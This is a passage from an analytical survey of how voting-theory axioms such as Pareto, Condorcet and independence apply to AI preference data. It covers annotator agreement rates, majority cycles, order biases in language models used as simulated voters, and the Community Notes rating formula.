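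A network might also help people discover rules to study. Hornischer and Terzopoulou suggest extracting a symbolic description of what their network learned. Kang, Han and Xia (2023), in *Learning to Explain Voting Rules*, trained decision trees to reproduce complicated rules such as Copeland and ranked pairs, and got high accuracy with trees small enough for people to read. The same method could produce a readable approximation of a network's rule, although the tree would not explain the cases where its output differs from the network's.

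A voting rule can be optimised to satisfy the axioms without a neural network. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* also starts from Borda and uses a search algorithm to adjust the points for each rank. For a single winner among seven alternatives, Borda's points, scaled to a maximum of 1, are 1, 0.83, 0.67, 0.5, 0.33, 0.17 and 0. The search changed them to 1, 0.69, 0.51, 0.30, 0.08, 0.05 and 0, which reduced violations from 1.0% to 0.8%. The improvement is small, but voters can still check the result by adding up points.

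## Evidence from annotators, user studies and deployed systems

Small groups of annotators are unanimous quite often, although few datasets make it possible to measure this. The frequency matters because violations of the Pareto and Condorcet principles would have little practical effect if annotators were rarely unanimous and rarely produced a Condorcet winner.

### How often annotators are unanimous

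Most preference datasets record one person's judgment of each item. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected feedback from 1,500 people on topics where disagreement is common, but each participant wrote their own opening prompt and rated answers to it from up to four models (*PRISM-X*, 2026). Nobody else judged those answers, so PRISM can't be used to measure how often people agree about the same responses or to test whether majority preferences form cycles. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the widely used HH dataset, with 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators, also has one annotator per prompt.

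Two datasets of chatbot responses, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, have several annotators for each pair of responses. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that annotators disagreed about the better response on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. They did not count a pair as a disagreement if every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference, so annotators were unanimous on at most 61% and 76% of pairs.

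*PrivacyAlign* (2026) covers AI agents whose responses may reveal private information. Two annotators judging the same pair of responses gave the same verdict 78.1% of the time. If every pair had two or three annotators, they were unanimous on 67% to 78% of pairs. The lower figure allows for two-to-one splits, in which one of the three pairings of annotators still agrees.

About 25% of the pairs in the Machine Deliberation data were unanimous, judging from the error rates that Nasipuri and colleagues report. Their Bradley–Terry reward had an error rate of 2.24% on unanimous pairs and 22.71% on other majority preferences, and the overall rate of 17.51% is a weighted average of the two.

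| Data | Items | People per item | Unanimous pairs | If everyone tossed a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 10,000 pairs | 4 | at most 61% | 12.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 12,000 pairs | 3 to 5 | at most 76% | 6 to 25% |
| *PrivacyAlign* | 1,350 pairs | 2.6 on average | about 67 to 78% | 25 to 50% |
| Machine Deliberation | 500 sets of four statements | 5 | about 25% | 6% |

The Pareto principle therefore applies to a good share of real comparisons, although unanimity becomes rarer as groups grow. If the pairs in the Machine Deliberation data were all equally disputed, ten people would be unanimous on only about 6% of them. The real figure would be higher because some pairs are less disputed than others. A developer who hires more annotators per item will still find fewer Pareto violations, because the principle applies less often.

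Agreement can also be high when people label single items. *STABLEVAL* (2026) reports that annotators were unanimous on 78.4% of 2,894 responses in ConvAbuse, a dataset about abusive language in conversations with chatbots. Each response had 3.3 labels on average. But these labels don't compare alternatives, so they aren't direct evidence about the Pareto principle.

### Why the rates may be too high

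Developers sometimes discard samples that annotators disagree about. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out those with high disagreement, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues had to restore them to get their figure of 24%.

The choice of candidate replies matters too. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that appeals to their faith, others a secular one. If all four candidates are secular, the annotators may agree on the best-written one, and the data will then show a unanimous preference for it over another secular reply. Adding a religious reply would not change that preference, but it would show that many of the same annotators liked neither of the two.

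Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that language models often omit responses that many people want. When they drew four responses at random from a model, the set included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time, on average across 21 models. When they asked for four responses representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. In their survey, 15,000 people in five countries each chose among responses to 20 of 60 prompts. The responses were written to express different values, and preferences varied widely within every country. A reward model can agree with every unanimous preference in its data and still fail to reflect what many people want, because nobody offered them that option.

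Most disagreements between annotators reflect different preferences rather than mistakes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined 100 disputed pairs from each of their two datasets and classified the causes, allowing several per pair. Response length contributed to 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%. More careful annotators would therefore still not reach unanimity in most of these cases, since some people want short answers and others want long ones.

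### How often majorities form cycles

To find a majority cycle, researchers need several people's rankings of at least three responses. Zhang, Milli and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, but the annotators chose only their favourite of four responses. A response chosen by more than half of them is a Condorcet winner. If the favourites split four, three, two and one, researchers can't tell whether there is a Condorcet winner, a cycle or neither, because they don't know how the annotators ranked the other responses.

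*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) collected full rankings of images from professional designers. For each of 80 prompts, five designers ranked the images produced by four AI models on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. Random rankings would be expected to produce a majority cycle among the four images on 21.1% of prompts. The observed rate was no higher than this for any criterion, so at least 64 of the 80 prompts had a Condorcet winner on each criterion.

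This is weaker evidence of order than it sounds, because with 80 prompts, chance alone shifts the rate by four or five percentage points. Only a rate below about 14% would clearly differ from random ranking. Zhu and colleagues' other measures show moderate agreement among the designers, more than chance would produce. In the released data, no single designer's comparisons formed a cycle, so any cycles came from combining the comparisons of designers who were individually consistent.

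Low rates among four options may not carry over to chatbots, which can produce any number of responses. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if at least three people rank n responses at random, the probability of a majority cycle is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. It therefore approaches certainty as n grows. The paper proves a similar result for a model in which some responses tend to be more popular than others. One reason is the number of places where a cycle can occur: four responses contain four groups of three, and fifty contain 19,600. But a cycle among poor responses does no harm if one good response beats them all, and people's preferences may have a structure that random rankings lack.

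Cycles can also look common because of what counts as a voter. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated language models as the alternatives and metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length as the voters. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of language models' knowledge. The search also covered every group of three metrics and every group of three models, and one cycle was enough for a subject to count. The result shows that models often rank differently on speed than on accuracy, but it doesn't measure how often people's preferences form cycles.

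The Machine Deliberation data are the best of these sources on how people rank text. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes how each group ranked four statements from the Habermas Machine, criticised the winner and then ranked revised versions. Nasipuri and colleagues don't report how often majority preferences formed cycles. Even if they did, the rate might not apply elsewhere, because a system designed to find common ground should produce fewer divisive statements than an ordinary chatbot.

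### Whether people accept the axioms

Such data can show when an axiom makes a difference, but not whether people want a rule to obey it. The economists Sandro Ambuehl and Douglas Bernheim studied this in a 2021 experiment, in which participants chose outcomes for groups based on the members' rankings. Few simply followed majorities, and most gave more weight to compromise options. In the five-voter profile, people who favor compromise would probably elect b, which nobody ranks last, over the Condorcet winner a.

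The finding counts against treating the Condorcet principle as the obvious meaning of "what the group wants", but it doesn't show that option b is the right choice. Participants may have assumed that voters strongly disliked the option they ranked last, and might have chosen option a if they had known that the two voters who ranked it last barely cared.

The wording of such studies matters because people can endorse a principle for rules but reject it for a particular outcome. Abramowitz and Mattei distinguish "the rule must be Pareto-efficient" from "the outcome must be Pareto-optimal". Someone who sees a single election can judge only the outcome. To test whether people accept anonymity or independence, researchers would have to show them at least two related elections, such as one before and one after two voters exchange ballots.

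People may also judge a rule by whether they win. In Abramowitz and Mattei's example, a researcher wants Plurality to decide a conference's best-paper award, but would accept any rule if their own paper won. Study designers can reduce this problem by asking participants about the rule before revealing the result, or by asking people with no stake in the result.

In 2022, Sharadhi Suryanarayana, David Sarne and Sarit Kraus tested whether explanations help people accept the result of a ranked vote, in experiments with more than 600 participants. Crowd workers wrote some of the explanations, and a program generated others from desirable properties of the voting rule. Explanations increased satisfaction and acceptance when the winner was the participant's least preferred candidate. The automatic explanations did about as well as the human ones on both measures and were better at reducing the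 belief that someone else should have won.

This supports justifying outcomes by axioms, at least as a way to reconcile losers to a result. But an explanation can persuade people without being a good reason. A stricter experiment could use the five-voter profile, giving one group of participants the Condorcet argument for a and another group the Borda argument for b. If both groups accepted their winner equally readily, that would be evidence that explanations persuade people, not that either axiom has merit. Both existing experiments also concerned small collective decisions, so they don't show whether users would accept the same principles for training a chatbot.

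### Language models as voters

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compares how people and language models fill in ballots. In an online experiment, 180 university students voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on 24 projects in Zurich, such as bike lanes and a children's festival. Simulated voters, 180 based on GPT-4 Turbo and 180 on LLaMA-2, then received the same instructions. Both models are now old.

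Kendall's τ measures the similarity of two collective rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one reverses the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. People, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 each voted in four ways, for example by approving projects or distributing points. The average τ between the results of different methods was 0.81 for people, 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2.

Yang and colleagues then reversed the order in which the projects were listed. LLaMA-2's collective ranking changed so much that its similarity to the original was −0.2. The new order affected GPT-4 less, but when they kept the original order and reversed only the projects' numbers, some of GPT-4's lowest-ranked projects rose to the top. These numbers belonged to the projects, although Hornischer and Terzopoulou describe them as belonging to the voters.

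Neither model simply favoured projects at the top of the list, and a project's number did not correlate significantly with its rank. The student data included no test of order effects, so the experiment can't show whether people are less sensitive to presentation than the models.

A neutrality test won't detect these effects because they concern the ballots, not the rule that combines them. Even if every simulated voter votes for whichever project is number 5, an auditor who swaps the names on completed ballots will find no violation. To detect the problem, the auditor has to change the list and ask the voters again.

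Developers face the same problem when they use models in place of annotators. Zhu and colleagues had six models choose between the images in their dataset, and found that the models more responsive to an image's content also tended to be more sensitive to its position. Giving each simulated voter the list in a different random order would keep any project from consistently benefiting from its place in the list, but it would not correct a bias towards certain kinds of project. GPT-4, for example, favoured transport projects much more than the students did. When Yang and colleagues described each student's interests to GPT-4, the similarity between its collective ranking and the students' rose from 0.39 to 0.54.

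### Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, aggregates the judgments of real people and departs from majority rule on purpose. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online textbook, sets out a simplified version. A contributor writes a note about a post, and other contributors rate how helpful it is. The system then fits a formula to the ratings of many notes by many people:

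rating of note j by rater i = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + pᵢ·qⱼ + error

Here μ is the general level of ratings, and αᵢ is higher for raters who are generous to all notes. The term pᵢ·qⱼ measures how well the rater's viewpoint, pᵢ, matches the note's slant, qⱼ. The system infers pᵢ and qⱼ from the ratings, so people who tend to like the same notes get similar values of p. The remaining term, βⱼ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for political agreement. The system shows the note if βⱼ reaches a fixed threshold.

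Suppose 70 raters have a viewpoint of 1, 30 have a viewpoint of −1, and all are equally generous. A rating is 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", μ is 0.2, and the threshold is 0.35.

| Note | Helpful to the 70 | Helpful to the 30 | Total helpful | β | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0.3 | no |
| B | 42 | 18 | 60 | 0.4 | yes |
| C | 70 | 6 | 76 | 0.4 | yes |

In this example, β is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus μ. Note A has rates of 100% and 0%, which average 50%, while note B has 60% on both sides. The system shows B and hides A, although more people found A helpful.

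Note C shows that the threshold matters. Four fifths of the smaller side reject the note, but the larger side's full support makes up for this. Only a threshold of 0.55 or more would guarantee that at least half of each side found a note helpful. The two sides' approval rates would then have to average at least 75%, which is impossible if either rate is below 50%.

The system violates the Condorcet principle if the alternatives are showing a note and hiding it. Note A stays hidden even though 70 of 100 raters favour showing it. Stanford's comparison of the method to finding a Condorcet winner across different subgroups is only a loose analogy, because the method is meant to stop the larger side from deciding alone.

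It also violates independence, because the result for a note depends on how its raters judged other notes. Suppose the 60 people who found B helpful had rated other notes so similarly that the system placed them all on one side and the remaining 40 on the other. The approval rates would become 100% and 0%, and B would no longer be shown, even though its own ratings were unchanged. As with Borda, ordinary users can understand the idea behind the rule, though few could check this calculation.

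Whether the system is anonymous depends on what counts as a ballot. It is anonymous if a ballot is a rater's entire rating history, because two raters who exchange histories also exchange viewpoints, and every note keeps its score. It is not anonymous if each rating is a separate ballot. Suppose the 18 people on the smaller side who found B helpful exchange only that rating with 18 people on the larger side who didn't. B still has 60 helpful ratings, but β falls to 0.23 and B disappears. In this example, each member of the smaller side has 2.3 times as much influence on a note's score as each member of the larger side, which is how the system gives the sides an equal say.

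Neutrality holds between notes because the formula uses only the ratings, so two notes that swap all their ratings also swap scores. Neutrality fails between showing and hiding a note, because notes are hidden by default. If half of each side finds a note helpful, β is 0.3 and the note stays hidden. Reversing every rater's verdict gives the same result.

The Pareto principle holds in the example when both sides take part. If all 100 raters find a note helpful, β is 0.8 and the system shows it. But if only the 70 raters on one side rate a note, and all of them find it helpful, the formula fits equally well whether the note is excellent or slanted towards their side. The system may then keep the note hidden despite unanimous approval, which is sensible because the people most likely to object haven't rated it.

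Community Notes replaces majority rule with a different standard of fairness, under which a note needs support from raters who usually disagree. Its use on a large platform shows that such a rule is practical, but not that it selects the most accurate notes or that users endorse the principle. The rule also protects only groups whose viewpoints the formula can distinguish. Suppose a tenth of the raters on each political side belong to a religious minority and find a note about their faith misleading, while everyone else finds it helpful. If the formula measures only political viewpoint, both sides have an approval rate of 90%, and the system shows the note.
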